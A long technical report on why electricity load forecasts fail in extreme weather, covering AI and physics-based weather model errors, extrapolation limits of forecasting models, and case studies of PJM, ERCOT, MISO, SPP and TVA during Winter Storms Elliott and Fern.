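Errors in forecasts of record temperatures have the opposite effect and make the load forecast too low. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The test data for 2020 contain about 163,000 heat records and 33,000 cold records, counting each place and time separately. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than ECMWF's model overall, but all of them were worse on the records at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times, which day-ahead load forecasts use. The AI models were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and the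 error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. In both cases, the load model adds too little demand for air conditioning or heating.

Those AI models give a single forecast. Newer ones produce a set of possible forecasts, which avoids some of the smoothing that weakens extremes. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of these newer models on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, forecast storm location better than ECMWF's set of forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but it still underestimated peak winds.

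Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones reduces that weakness by also training on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the model's average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's set of forecasts, and its wind speeds were more accurate than those of a specialized US hurricane model. Alet and colleagues say this challenges the view that machine learning does poorly on extremes. The result is still consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, because the database includes many Category 5 storms. AI can evidently forecast rare storms well when the training data contain similar ones, but forecasting storms stronger than any in the data remains a separate problem.

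Forecasts can also fail when a typhoon takes an unusual track. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall from 2020 to 2024 but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Missing a turn could affect a city's load forecast more than getting the wind speed wrong, because the turn can determine whether the city closes at all.

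### Conditions beyond the training range

A load model can also fail with perfect weather data if the weather is outside the range it was trained on. In an invented example, the coldest hour in the training data was −5°C, with a load of 30,000 MW. Below that temperature, load rises by 450 MW for each degree it gets colder, perhaps because heat pumps become less efficient and electric backup heaters switch on. At −15°C, the actual load is therefore 30,000 + 10 × 450 = 34,500 MW.

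| Model | How it extends the record | Forecast at −15°C (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Adds 300 MW per degree, as in milder weather | 33,000 | −4.3% |
| Decision tree | Repeats the load of the coldest group | 30,000 | −13.0% |

A decision tree sorts past hours into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature was below −4°C, and predicts the average load of each group. If −4°C is the lowest dividing line, −15°C gets the same forecast as −5°C. XGBoost, which Wu and colleagues tested at PJM, adds up the predictions of many trees and has the same limit, because each tree's prediction stays constant below its lowest dividing line. Yesterday's load can raise the forecast during a long cold spell, but the trees treat any load above the highest in the training data the same as that highest load. XGBoost's lower average error at PJM is therefore weak evidence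 of how it would perform in unprecedented cold.

Neural networks' forecasts outside the training data are harder to predict. These networks combine many units, each applying a fixed curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. In many modern networks, the curve is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Far enough outside the training data, no more units cross their thresholds, so the forecast continues in a straight line. Its slope depends on the coldest hours in the record and may be unreliable if there were few of them. Other networks use S-shaped curves that level off, so their forecasts flatten out in extreme cold, much like a tree's forecasts.

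In the weather studies, large networks tended to predict extremes that were less extreme than what occurred. Zhang and colleagues describe an implicit soft cap on predictions, near the most extreme value in the training data at that location. Networks that forecast electricity demand are much smaller and use different inputs, so this is only indirect evidence about them, but it suggests that engineers shouldn't count on a network to continue a trend beyond the range of its training data.

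Regression models with curved terms can become unreliable beyond the temperatures in their data. Li's model uses temperature, its square and its cube. Beyond the data, the cube grows fastest, so small details of the fit can determine whether the curve shoots upward or turns down. In its 2024 long-term forecast, PJM instead added a variable that gives load a separate slope in very cold weather. This allows for a steeper rise, but PJM still needs data from some very cold hours to estimate the slope.

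Temperature can also change faster than it did anywhere in the training data, even when it stays within the range the data covers. PJM (2023) ranks the 12-hour temperature drops since January 2014 that ended below 15°F. The largest was 29°F, in December 2022, and the next two were 22°F and 19°F. A model trained on the smaller drops would have had to extrapolate by 7°F, even if its training data included many hours at the final temperature.

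In extreme heat or cold, a model underestimates demand if its predictions level off or rise too slowly as temperatures become more extreme. In a typhoon, a model can overestimate demand if it doesn't extend the effect of wind and rain beyond the range in its training data, because it then misses some of the fall in demand.

### Missing inputs

PJM's short-term models use past load and weather, the day of the week and a holiday flag as inputs (PJM, 2023). None of these inputs shows whether offices have closed or power lines are down. When demand depends heavily on a missing input, the trained model gives the best average forecast for the inputs it has, and that forecast may be wrong every day.

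The typhoon example from the previous section shows why. The city's load was 9,200 MW with offices open and 7,820 MW with offices closed, before any outages. Suppose the training data contain many days with this weather, and offices closed on one in five of them. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.8 × 9,200 + 0.2 × 7,820 = 8,924 MW, which is 14% too high when offices close and 3% too low when they stay open. Training on more such days would not correct these errors, because the average would still be about 8,924 MW.

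A model that lacks data on closures and outages usually forecasts too high. Other missing inputs make it forecast too low. For example, if many households have bought electric heaters since the training period, the model will underestimate demand in the next cold spell. People's behaviour can also keep load away from its usual pattern for several days after the weather has returned to normal, as Zimmermann and Ziel (2025) note in *Spatial Meteorological, Socio-Economic, and Political Risks in Probabilistic Electricity Demand Forecasting*.

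### Training for the average hour

Most training minimizes the sum of squared errors over the whole record. Three years contain 26,280 hours, and a storm that disrupts load for one day accounts for 24 of them, less than 0.1%.

If the typical error is 2% in ordinary hours and 15% in the storm, the squared errors add up to 26,256 × 4 = 105,024 for the ordinary hours and 24 × 225 = 5,400 for the storm, which is about 5% of the total. Training would not select a version of the model that forecast the storm perfectly if its typical error in ordinary hours was above about 2.05%, because its total squared error would be higher. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so if training minimized absolute errors instead, the storm would contribute only 0.7%.

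Training on past data pulls forecasts toward ordinary load, so they tend to be too low in severe cold and too high in typhoons. Average scores such as mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) also mostly reflect ordinary conditions, so they can hide these errors when operators use them to judge models. A critic of the practice told S&P Global that the misses matter more than the average.

Engineers can give storm hours more weight in training. Sun and colleagues note that this can help with rare events in the training data but not with events absent from it. The extra weight also magnifies the peculiarities of the few storms on record. For example, a model that gives 24 hours of one storm the weight of 2,400 may learn patterns that arose only because the storm hit on a Sunday.

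Another option is to penalize one direction of error more heavily. In *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting*, Gadde, Alexander and colleagues (2025) score models with a measure that gives under-forecasts more weight, because shortages cost more than surpluses. They tested it only on synthetic load data. Training on such a measure would raise all forecasts, which would help in severe cold but worsen the over-forecasting that is usual in typhoons.

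### Rare conditions that coincide

Severe cold on a holiday is much rarer than either on its own. If each winter has five holidays, three years of data contain 15 winter holidays. If one winter day in 30 is severely cold, there is a 60% chance that none of those 15 holidays was severely cold.

A model whose training data has no severely cold holidays has to combine the effects of cold and holidays from separate examples. Suppose load is 100,000 MW on a mild working day, severe cold adds 40,000 MW and a holiday normally removes 10,000 MW. Adding these effects gives a forecast of 130,000 MW. But in severe cold, empty offices still need heating to protect their pipes, and people at home run their heaters all day. If the holiday removes only 3,000 MW, the actual load is 137,000 MW and the forecast is about 5% too low. A more flexible model can let the holiday effect vary with temperature, but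 it needs data from cold holidays to learn that relationship.

Winter Storm Elliott brought this combination in December 2022, when PJM's forecasts were about 8% below the actual peak on two successive days, according to a PJM summary that PA Environment Daily (2023) reprinted. PJM has also erred in the other direction, overestimating load in the winter storm of late January 2026, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*, a page of news summaries.

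Checking each input separately can miss an unprecedented combination. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Wind and humidity near the ground were both high for the area but within the range of the training data. Together they carried more moisture northward than in any earlier event there, and the rainfall was almost twice the previous maximum. A load forecaster could similarly be wrongly reassured that tomorrow's temperature, wind and calendar conditions have each occurred before, even if they have never occurred together.

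Errors also arise in training when several conditions change at once, because the model cannot separate their effects on load. Zimmermann and Ziel give the example of France's first COVID-19 lockdown in spring 2020, when load fell sharply just as the weather warmed. Several public holidays followed during the lockdown. On Easter Monday the temperature dropped, which would normally raise load in France, but the holiday and the lockdown may have hidden the increase. If a model attributes too much of the fall in load to warmth, its forecasts will be too low on warm days once shops reopen.

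Typhoons cause the same problem because rain, cooler air, closures and outages arrive within hours of one another. A model with only weather inputs may attribute all of the fall in load to rain. It will then forecast too low on the next day of heavy rain when offices are open and the network is intact.

### Storm days left in the training data

Unless someone marks the hours of an outage, the model treats the low meter readings as evidence that customers wanted less power.

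Li found such days in the east coast data. In one of the three areas the utility supplies, load was extraordinarily low on 8–10 October 2016 and 13–17 September 2018, and Li suspected outages on local circuits. The dates match Hurricanes Matthew and Florence, which hit the Carolinas. Li left these eight days out of the error calculations. That is reasonable for comparing models on normal days, but it also removes the hours when an operator most needs to know the error. Li excluded no days in the smallest area, even though its lowest reading was 16.1 MW against an average of 149.3 MW, so some disrupted hours may have remained in the data.

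A few outage hours hardly affect a simple model, for the same reason that training gives storms little weight, but they can distort a flexible one more. For example, a decision tree might have a group for very windy hours that contains only 20 examples. If outages had cut load to 60% of normal in eight of them, the tree would forecast the group's average, which is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 100% = 84% of normal. In an equally windy hour without outages, that forecast would be 16% too low.

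Storm days can also affect the forecast through recent-load inputs, even if engineers have removed them from the training data. If *b*, the basic load model's weight on yesterday's load, is 0.5 and a normal day's load is 10,000 MW, then after a normal day yesterday's load contributes 5,000 MW to the forecast, and the calendar and temperature contribute the other 5,000 MW. After the typhoon day in the earlier example, when the load was 7,429 MW, the forecast is 5,000 + 0.5 × 7,429 = 8,715 MW. If demand has returned to normal, that is 13% too low.

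How soon the false dip appears after a storm depends on which past loads the model uses. Li's model uses the load from 48 hours earlier, because yesterday's full readings are not available when the forecast is due, so the dip appears two days after the storm. Gadde and colleagues include the load from 24 hours and from a week earlier, which would produce one dip the next day and another a week after the storm, when few people would think to look for a storm effect.

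Recent load is still a useful input, because while a third of customers are without power, yesterday's low reading brings the forecast closer to the load the operator has to supply. But if load recovers faster than the model expects, the forecast can go from too high on the day of the storm to too low a day or two later. After a cold spell the error is reversed, because high loads from the cold days make the forecast too high for the first mild day.

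### What more data would cure

Collecting more years of the same records would help with some of these faults:

| Source of error | Would more of the same records help? |
|---|---|
| Wrong weather forecast | Not in the load model, though more storm data can improve weather models |
| Conditions beyond the training range | Yes, if the new records include the extremes |
| Missing input | No, until someone records the input |
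| Training for the average hour | Only partly, because storms remain a tiny share of all hours |
| Coinciding conditions | Yes, but useful examples accumulate slowly |
| Storm days in the data | No, unless someone marks or corrects them |

Thirty years of records contain more cold snaps than three years do, but the older records date from when the region had different heating and industry and few data centers. Adding them reduces covariate shift but may increase concept shift.

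An operator can update a model as readings arrive during an event, but *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the readings from extreme periods are often too few and too late for a reliable update. For a day-ahead forecast of a one-day storm, the first useful readings come after the operator has scheduled the power plants.

Records from other places are more likely to help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure was just as low, because they develop differently. In a study of Dubai's record rain, Sun and colleagues found that two AI models forecast it well five days ahead. They attributed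 this to training on comparable storms in other regions and found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

They also found that AI models did poorly on some extreme rain that was within the range of the global training data. This was partly because examples were scarce, and partly because neural networks have difficulty learning small, sharp features, a tendency known as spectral bias that more data alone would not remove. A neural network that forecasts electricity demand could underestimate a short morning peak for the same reason.

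By analogy, a model might be able to forecast demand at −15°C on a grid that has never recorded that temperature if it is trained on data from one that has. The two regions would need similar heating, because demand where most homes burn gas is a poor guide to demand where they rely on heat pumps. I know of no physical law that guarantees this will work, and the weather experiments support it only indirectly.

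Synthetic storms can extend the weather record further. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until it turned toward the US east coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could help train weather models, but they have no load readings. A load forecaster would still have to estimate which offices would close, which lines would fail and how quickly customers would get their power back.

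## Forecast errors recorded in winter storms, heat waves and smoke

The best record of large load forecast errors comes from Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed the eastern two-thirds of the United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. The same cold air reached one grid operator after another within about three days, and most of them had forecast too little load. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) then investigated jointly. PJM made the opposite error during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, when it forecast a record load that did not occur.

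The table lists the main cases. PJM's figures for Elliott come from its own report on the storm. Those for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies about 10 million people in seven southeastern states, come from TVA's *Winter Storm Elliott After-Action Report* (2023). S&P Global (2023) collected the Elliott figures for ERCOT in Texas, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) in the central states, and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) on the Great Plains. The Fern forecast comes from PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), and the upper bound on actual load comes from *Winter Storm Fern*, by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026).

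| Operator and day | Lead time | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error | Likely main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 23 Dec 2022 | 1 day | 126,968 | 136,010 | −6.6% | Load model |
| PJM, 24 Dec 2022 | 1 day | 121,723 | 131,113 | −7.2% | Load model |
| MISO, 23 Dec 2022 | 1 day | 100,033 | 105,916 | −5.6% | Load model |
| ERCOT, 22 Dec 2022 | 1 day | 67,775 | 73,658 | −8.0% | Weather forecast |
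| TVA, 23 Dec 2022 | 1 day | 31,163 | 33,425 | −6.8% | Both |
| SPP, during Elliott | – | – | – | About −9% | Load model |
| PJM, 27 Jan 2026 | 5 days | 147,347 | Under 140,000 | Over +5% | Weather forecast |

The last column is a judgement based on the operators' explanations. Only a backcast could settle it.

### PJM in Winter Storm Elliott

Many grid operators try to keep their forecast error near or below 3%. PJM's error at the daily peak exceeded 3% on only one day from 1 to 23 December, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). That day was presumably the 23rd.

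PJM's first forecast for the 23rd, made several days ahead, was 14% below the eventual peak (Willson, 2023, *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’*), which implies a forecast of about 117,000 MW. The day-ahead forecast of 126,968 MW was much closer, partly because PJM's staff had raised it by hand.

The daily load pattern was as unusual as the peak. Winter load normally peaks in the morning and evening and dips in between. On 23 December it climbed for most of the day as the cold moved in, from 88,237 MW in the hour ending at 5 a.m. to 130,856 MW in the hour ending at 6 p.m. It then fell very little overnight. PJM found that the lowest load on 24 December was higher than the highest load on that date in any of the previous ten years.

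PJM told S&P Global that its model "had never seen the conditions" of 23 December, when an unprecedented fall in temperature coincided with a holiday and a weekend. Strong winds, ice and snow accompanied the cold, unusually early in the winter. PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included no cold this extreme and no Christmas Eve on a Saturday, which had last occurred in 2016.

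PJM checked federal heating statistics to see whether its customers had switched to electric heating since the training period, which would have been a concept shift. It found no sign of a significant transition. Covariate shift, together with the rare coincidence of cold and a holiday, is therefore the better explanation.

A poor weather forecast is unlikely to account for most of the error. PJM's winter load changes by roughly 1,050 MW per degree Fahrenheit, so the temperature forecast would have had to be almost 9°F too warm across the whole region to cause a 9,042 MW shortfall. PJM's list of the main causes includes the severe cold, the speed of the temperature drop and the holiday, but no such forecast error. The 9°F estimate is rough because load may rise more steeply in extreme cold and high wind, in which case a smaller temperature error could have caused the same shortfall.

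The size of the error depends on the peak figure used. The 136,010 MW figure adds back demand response, the load that customers cut on PJM's orders. PJM estimated those cuts at about 1,100 MW on the 23rd. If all of that fell in the peak hour, the metered peak was about 134,900 MW and the forecast was 5.9% too low. Including the cuts is fairer because the forecast was of what customers wanted to use. S&P Global gives a higher peak of roughly 140,500 MW, and an earlier PJM summary put the error at about 8%.

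The figures for 24 December are less certain. PJM's report gives the day's peak as 131,113 MW in its discussion of the forecast, but mentions an evening peak of about 136,000 MW in its account of the day's events. A presentation by FERC and NERC staff, quoted in Power Magazine, put the worst day-ahead errors for that day at up to 5%, for two operators, but PJM's own figures work out to an error of more than 7%.

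### MISO, SPP and TVA

MISO's explanation resembles PJM's. A spokesperson told S&P Global that MISO had searched its December data and found "zero days that came close" to the temperatures expected for the 23rd. MISO's territory reaches Minnesota, so its records presumably include equally cold January days. But January days are an imperfect substitute, because late December has shorter daylight, Christmas lighting and many people on holiday.

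SPP gave two reasons for an error of about 9%. It had too little data on extreme wind chill to know how load would respond, and its models may have lowered the forecast because of predicted snow and ice that never arrived. The second reason is partly a weather error, but the wrong precipitation forecast would have had little effect if the models had not associated snow with low demand. SPP was only guessing that they had. Such an association could have come from earlier storms in which snow closed businesses or ice brought down power lines.

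TVA blamed the weather more directly. It had tracked the storm for a week, but the cold arrived faster and was more severe than forecast. By 4:30 a.m. on 23 December, demand was already nearly 1,500 MW above the forecast. At 8 a.m. the average temperature across TVA's system was 3°F, the lowest since February 1996. Even with a perfect temperature forecast, TVA's model would have had no recent winter that cold to draw on, so some of the error probably came from the model.

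TVA's true error was probably larger than the table shows. Before dawn on the 23rd, TVA called on industrial customers with interruptible contracts to use less, which cut demand by 1,612 MW. After the evening peak, when TVA began planning for the next day, industrial use was still about 5% lower. If the full 1,612 MW cut was still in effect at the peak, demand without it would have been about 35,000 MW, and the forecast was about 11% too low.

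FERC and NERC staff add such reductions back before calculating errors. The largest day-ahead error they found for 23 December was 11.6%, according to the presentation that Power Magazine quotes. The presentation does not name the operator.

Operators usually forecast high out of caution, Travis Kavulla of NRG Energy, a power company, told Willson, so it is unusual for so many to forecast too low at once. Their models all relied on the recent past, which for most of them included no comparable storm, so they erred in the same direction. Shared errors matter because an operator that runs short normally buys power from its neighbours. FERC and NERC found that load in the US part of the Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that covers most of the country east of the Rockies, rose by 132,000 MW in 14 hours. Most operators reached their highest loads within a few hours of one another.

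### An early cold front in Texas

Texas is the clearest case of a demand forecast error caused by the weather forecast. On 22 December, the front reached the major cities several hours earlier than forecast, and the cold behind it was more intense than forecast, according to ERCOT (2023). Temperatures commonly fell by 10 to 20°F within minutes. If a forecast has such a sharp front arriving three hours late, it will be 10 to 20°F too warm for those three hours, even if it gets the temperatures before and after the front right. Even an accurate load model will forecast too little demand when given those temperatures.

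A software update also contributed to ERCOT's errors by making its models subtract the usual holiday reduction twice. This particularly affected the forecasts for 23 and 24 December. The day-ahead forecast for the 23rd was 4% below the hourly record of 73,910 MW set that morning.

ERCOT also published the forecasts it had made on each of the five days before the peaks of 24 and 25 December. Load peaked in the hour ending at 8 a.m. on both days, at 65,570 MW and 60,870 MW.

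| Lead time | Forecast for 24 Dec (MW) | Error | Forecast for 25 Dec (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 64,153 | −2.2% | 47,961 | −21.2% |
| 4 days | 63,400 | −3.3% | 50,523 | −17.0% |
| 3 days | 62,479 | −4.7% | 56,804 | −6.7% |
| 2 days | 64,034 | −2.3% | 59,128 | −2.9% |
| 1 day | 64,614 | −1.5% | 58,262 | −4.3% |

All ten forecasts were too low, and they did not improve steadily as each day approached. The forecast for the 24th was better five days ahead than three days ahead, and the one for Christmas Day got slightly worse on the last day. ERCOT reports that the weather forecasts changed considerably from one run to the next. ERCOT also switched to simpler backup models from an outside vendor during the storm, so some of the changes in the table reflect a different model rather than better information. The double subtraction probably also contributed to the 21% error for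 Christmas Day, since few days have a larger holiday effect.

### Why New England did better

ISO New England, the grid operator for the six New England states, forecast its peak demand almost exactly. Its spokesperson, Matt Kakley, told S&P Global that he could not point to one reason but offered two likely ones.

Fewer New England homes rely on electric heating, so each degree of cold adds fewer megawatts. Errors in the temperature forecast, or in the model's estimate of how load responds to extreme cold, therefore have a smaller effect on the load forecast.

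Kakley also thought that New England's temperatures on Christmas Eve were closer to normal than those in other regions, which gave the software more comparable days to learn from. If he was right, demand was easier to forecast in New England, and the region's success is weak evidence that its models were better than PJM's or MISO's.

ISO New England's forecast was less accurate outside the peak hours. The Arctic air moved farther east than forecasters had projected, and colder-than-expected temperatures pushed load above the forecast. A score based only on the daily peak would not have shown this error.

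### Demand errors and generator failures

Power plant failures also contributed to the problems in Elliott, and in PJM and TVA they mattered more than forecast errors. No operator had planned for failures on that scale. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation in the eastern United States was unexpectedly out of service, a record for a winter storm. Equipment froze or broke, and gas wells and pipelines could not deliver enough fuel.

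PJM entered 23 December expecting about 158,000 MW of operating capacity. If all of it had worked, PJM could have met the 136,010 MW peak with about 22,000 MW to spare, despite the poor forecast. But outages rose by 19,591 MW, from 13,449 MW in the hour ending at 5 a.m. to 33,040 MW in the hour ending at 6 p.m. As a rough comparison, that increase was more than twice the forecast error of 9,042 MW.

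Together, the forecast error and the outages cut PJM's margin by almost 29,000 MW, to about 2,400 MW before exports to neighbours. With an accurate load forecast and the same outages, PJM would have started with no known shortfall and would probably have scheduled more plants. It might still have had trouble, because owners reported 92% of the outages less than an hour ahead or after they happened.

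Conditions worsened the next morning, when about 47,000 MW of PJM's fleet was unavailable and the forced outage rate reached 24%, compared with a normal winter rate of about 4.7%. PJM asked the public to save electricity and narrowly avoided cutting customers off.

TVA cut customers off for the first time in its 90-year history. Its forecast of 31,163 MW would have required about 90% of its available capacity, but demand rose until TVA needed about 97%. It could have met that demand if it had not also lost 6,705 MW of generation by 9 a.m., about three times the 2,262 MW by which its forecast missed the day's peak. At 9:31 it ordered local power companies to reduce load by 5%, and the order stood for a little over two hours. On the 24th the reduction reached 10% and lasted more than five hours in all. TVA had bought enough power from other systems to cover its forecast that day, but those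 systems stopped delivering because they had emergencies of their own.

Of the operators in the table with published forecasts, ERCOT in Texas had the largest day-ahead error and the least trouble. About 8,000 MW of additional generation failed, but ERCOT's main measure of reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, and it declares an emergency at 2,300 MW. The amount of working capacity an operator has left therefore determines whether an 8% error is dangerous or only expensive.

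The two kinds of failure are partly linked. Kavulla argued that a plant owner who expects low demand is less likely to buy gas in advance. FERC and NERC found that many gas plant owners had not arranged for fuel in advance, and there was none left to buy by the time operators called on their plants. A higher load forecast might have led some of those owners to secure gas earlier. But instruments would still have frozen, and because gas production was falling sharply, some of the gas those owners secured would have left other plants short. How much a higher forecast would have helped is unknown.

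Duke Energy cut off about 500,000 customers in the Carolinas. South Carolina's Office of Regulatory Staff found that the company had significantly underestimated demand and failed to update its forecasts, and that power plants and software had also failed (Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’*).

Generator failures can also distort the record of forecast errors. When an operator cuts customers off, metered load falls below what they would have used, and a forecast that was too low can look accurate. The extreme case is Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when ERCOT disconnected 20,000 MW of load. Metered hourly load peaked at 69,812 MW, while ERCOT's backcast, an estimate of load without the cuts, peaked at 76,819 MW. A forecast that matched the backcast peak would look 10% too high against the metered peak.

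### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern brought heavy snow, sleet and ice to PJM's region between 23 and 26 January 2026, and severe cold for days afterwards. On 22 January, PJM forecast a load of 147,347 MW for 8 a.m. on the 27th, which would have broken the winter record of about 144,000 MW from January 2025. Hourly load stayed below 140,000 MW throughout the storm and its aftermath, so the forecast was at least 7,347 MW too high.

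The error in the five-day forecast for Fern cannot fairly be compared with the day-ahead errors for Elliott. PJM's first forecast for 23 December 2022 and ERCOT's first forecast for Christmas Day that year had much larger errors at similar lead times. The Fern forecast still had consequences, because PJM had to schedule many gas plants before the weekend.

PJM had started from the record set a year earlier, then added about 2,000 MW for load growth since then and another 2,000 MW or so for colder forecast temperatures. But on the 27th, the effective temperature, which takes wind into account, was 6°F warmer than forecast. At about 1,050 MW per degree, that explains 6,300 MW of the error. At least 1,000 MW had other causes.

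The weather forecasts were too cold all week, even those made a day ahead. The effective temperature on 30 January was 5°F warmer than forecast three days earlier. Persistent errors like these are harder for an operator to manage than alternating ones because they don't offset each other from one day to the next.

PJM's other explanation was that schools and government offices stayed closed longer than usual. Parts of the region had 10 to 20 inches of snow, which hardly melted in the cold. PJM has to publish its day-ahead load forecast by 1 p.m., but schools typically announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., hours before the morning peak. The later forecast that PJM uses for its 6 p.m. reliability assessment also comes before these announcements. The announcements have no common format, and PJM has no simple way to convert them into megawatts. PJM also said that remote work has made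 closures more common, which would make this a slow concept shift as well as a storm effect.

Romero Luna reports both explanations as PJM's "possible reasons" and does not estimate how much each contributed. A comparison with the previous winter suggests that closures, or something else besides temperature, mattered. The coldest effective temperature, averaged over the region, was 0°F in both January 2025 and late January 2026, but the later peak was about 4,000 MW lower. PJM estimated that underlying load had grown by 2,000 MW in the meantime, which makes the gap roughly 6,000 MW. Both temperatures were observed, so a bad weather forecast cannot explain that gap. The comparison is crude because the coldest moment may have fallen at different hours in the two years, and the record was set on a Wednesday with its own local circumstances.

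Fern's main harm was financial. Uplift payments to power plants came to $805 million from 24 January to 2 February. The over-forecast accounts for some of that, but gas cost more than $100 per million British thermal units at some trading points, and PJM also scheduled extra plants because it doubted that all of them would start.

Generators performed much better than in Elliott, with 24,273 MW, or 13.26% of the fleet, out of service. At Elliott's rate of 24%, the fleet would have lost nearly 20,000 MW more. PJM had overestimated load by 7,347 MW, which would have covered little more than a third of that additional loss. Outages from fuel problems fell the most, from about 9,500 MW at the peak of Elliott to about 1,600 MW, while those from equipment failures still reached 18,000 MW. PJM had enough power on 24 January to sell up to 3,000 MW of emergency energy to MISO.

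### Heat waves and wildfire smoke

PJM's highest ten-day average load before Fern was 118,961 MW, recorded from 22 June to 1 July 2025 during a heat wave, according to Romero Luna. Load during Fern averaged 125,573 MW. Summer peaks are higher than winter ones, but load falls further at night in a heat wave than in severe cold, when heaters run around the clock.

PJM's average forecast error at the daily peak was 2.09% in June 2026, higher than in January or February, the months of Winter Storm Fern and its aftermath. On a peak of 150,000 MW, 2.09% is about 3,100 MW, which a temperature error of only 1.2°F could cause on the hottest days. Small weather errors can therefore explain typical summer misses without any fault in the load model, but the monthly average is not proof of this because it includes mild days as well as hot ones.

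Heat waves also present fewer of the difficulties that the load model faced in Elliott. They come nearly every summer, so three years of training data contain several, and they seldom close offices. Load would be harder to forecast in a heat wave that broke records by a wide margin, for the same reasons as in record cold.

In 2023, smoke from Canadian wildfires cut PJM's load by more than 3% at times. On an afternoon when load would otherwise be 100,000 MW, that is more than 3,000 MW, about the average error in June peak forecasts. Smoke blocks sunlight, so the air stays cooler, buildings absorb less heat through roofs and windows, and air conditioners use less power. Rooftop solar panels also produce less, so load falls by less than air conditioning use does.

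Smoke can cause both weather error and model error. A weather forecast that leaves out smoke will predict too high a temperature, and a backcast with the observed temperature will remove that part of the demand error. The reduced sunlight on buildings and solar panels is harder to model. A demand model that measures sunlight only by cloud cover may treat a smoky sky as clear, and its forecast will be wrong even when the temperature is right.

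## How operators notice that a forecast is failing

PJM was slow to raise its demand forecast on 23 December 2022, the first day of Winter Storm Elliott in its region. According to *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023), a critical review of PJM's handling of the storm, the forecast for 6 p.m. was 125,475 MW at both 5:45 a.m. and 11:45 a.m. By 5:45 p.m. PJM had raised it to 130,409 MW, which was still more than 4% too low.

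Operators can look for signs that a forecast is wrong before, during and after an event. Checks made the day before leave the most time to start power plants, but they are the least certain because operators cannot yet compare the forecast with measured load.

### Comparing tomorrow with past days

The simplest check is to compare each of tomorrow's inputs with its highest and lowest values in the training data. If the forecast low is 3°F and the coldest hour in the data was 9°F, the model has to extrapolate. This check takes seconds, but it misses new combinations of familiar values, such as severe cold on a holiday.

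A distance check looks at all the inputs together. It measures how far tomorrow, *x*, is from a past day, *y*:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[ ((*x*₁ − *y*₁)/*s*₁)² + ((*x*₂ − *y*₂)/*s*₂)² + … ]

Each input has its own term, and *s* is that input's standard deviation in the training data, so that degrees and miles per hour count on the same scale. The operator finds the past day with the smallest distance. In this invented example, the nearest past day is still some way off:

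| Input | Tomorrow | Nearest past day | Standard deviation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature | 5°F | 11°F | 12°F | 0.5 |
| Largest 12-hour fall in temperature | 29°F | 17°F | 6°F | 2.0 |
| Average wind speed | 25 mph | 20 mph | 5 mph | 1.0 |

The distance is √(0.25 + 4 + 1) = 2.3. If 99% of days in the training data have another day within 1.2, tomorrow is very unusual and the operator should distrust the model. Averaging the distances to the five nearest days is safer, because a single extreme day in the record could otherwise make tomorrow look normal.

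Operators also need to check the load data from the past days whose weather was closest to the forecast. Winter Storm Elliott was colder in Texas than anything in the previous 15 years except Winter Storm Uri in 2021, when ERCOT cut off customers on a large scale. In *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, Woodfin (2023) told ERCOT's board that the models had no load data for such cold without those cuts. A distance check would have found Uri's similar weather, but the load recorded then was useless for forecasting demand in such cold because it left out the customers who had been cut off.

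PJM's models used three years of data, which left out earlier days that would have been useful comparisons for 23 December 2022. Sotkiewicz points to 30 January 2014, when load peaked at 136,437 MW in similar cold, and advises forecasters to look at the weather and ignore the calendar. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists two more days that were about as cold, with peaks of 143,400 MW in February 2015 and 138,100 MW in January 2019. All three peaks were at least 9,000 MW above PJM's day-ahead forecast for 23 December. None of these days fell just before Christmas, and Sotkiewicz chose his with hindsight, but a gap that large was still a reason to question the forecast.

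Distance checks detect covariate shift, but they miss concept shift unless something in the inputs reflects it. If office closures are not among the inputs, a typhoon that closes every office looks like an ordinary rainy day. The season's first cold spell can cause a similar problem. PJM listed it as a modelling challenge in its review of December 2025, although that month's coldest day was milder than several days the previous January.

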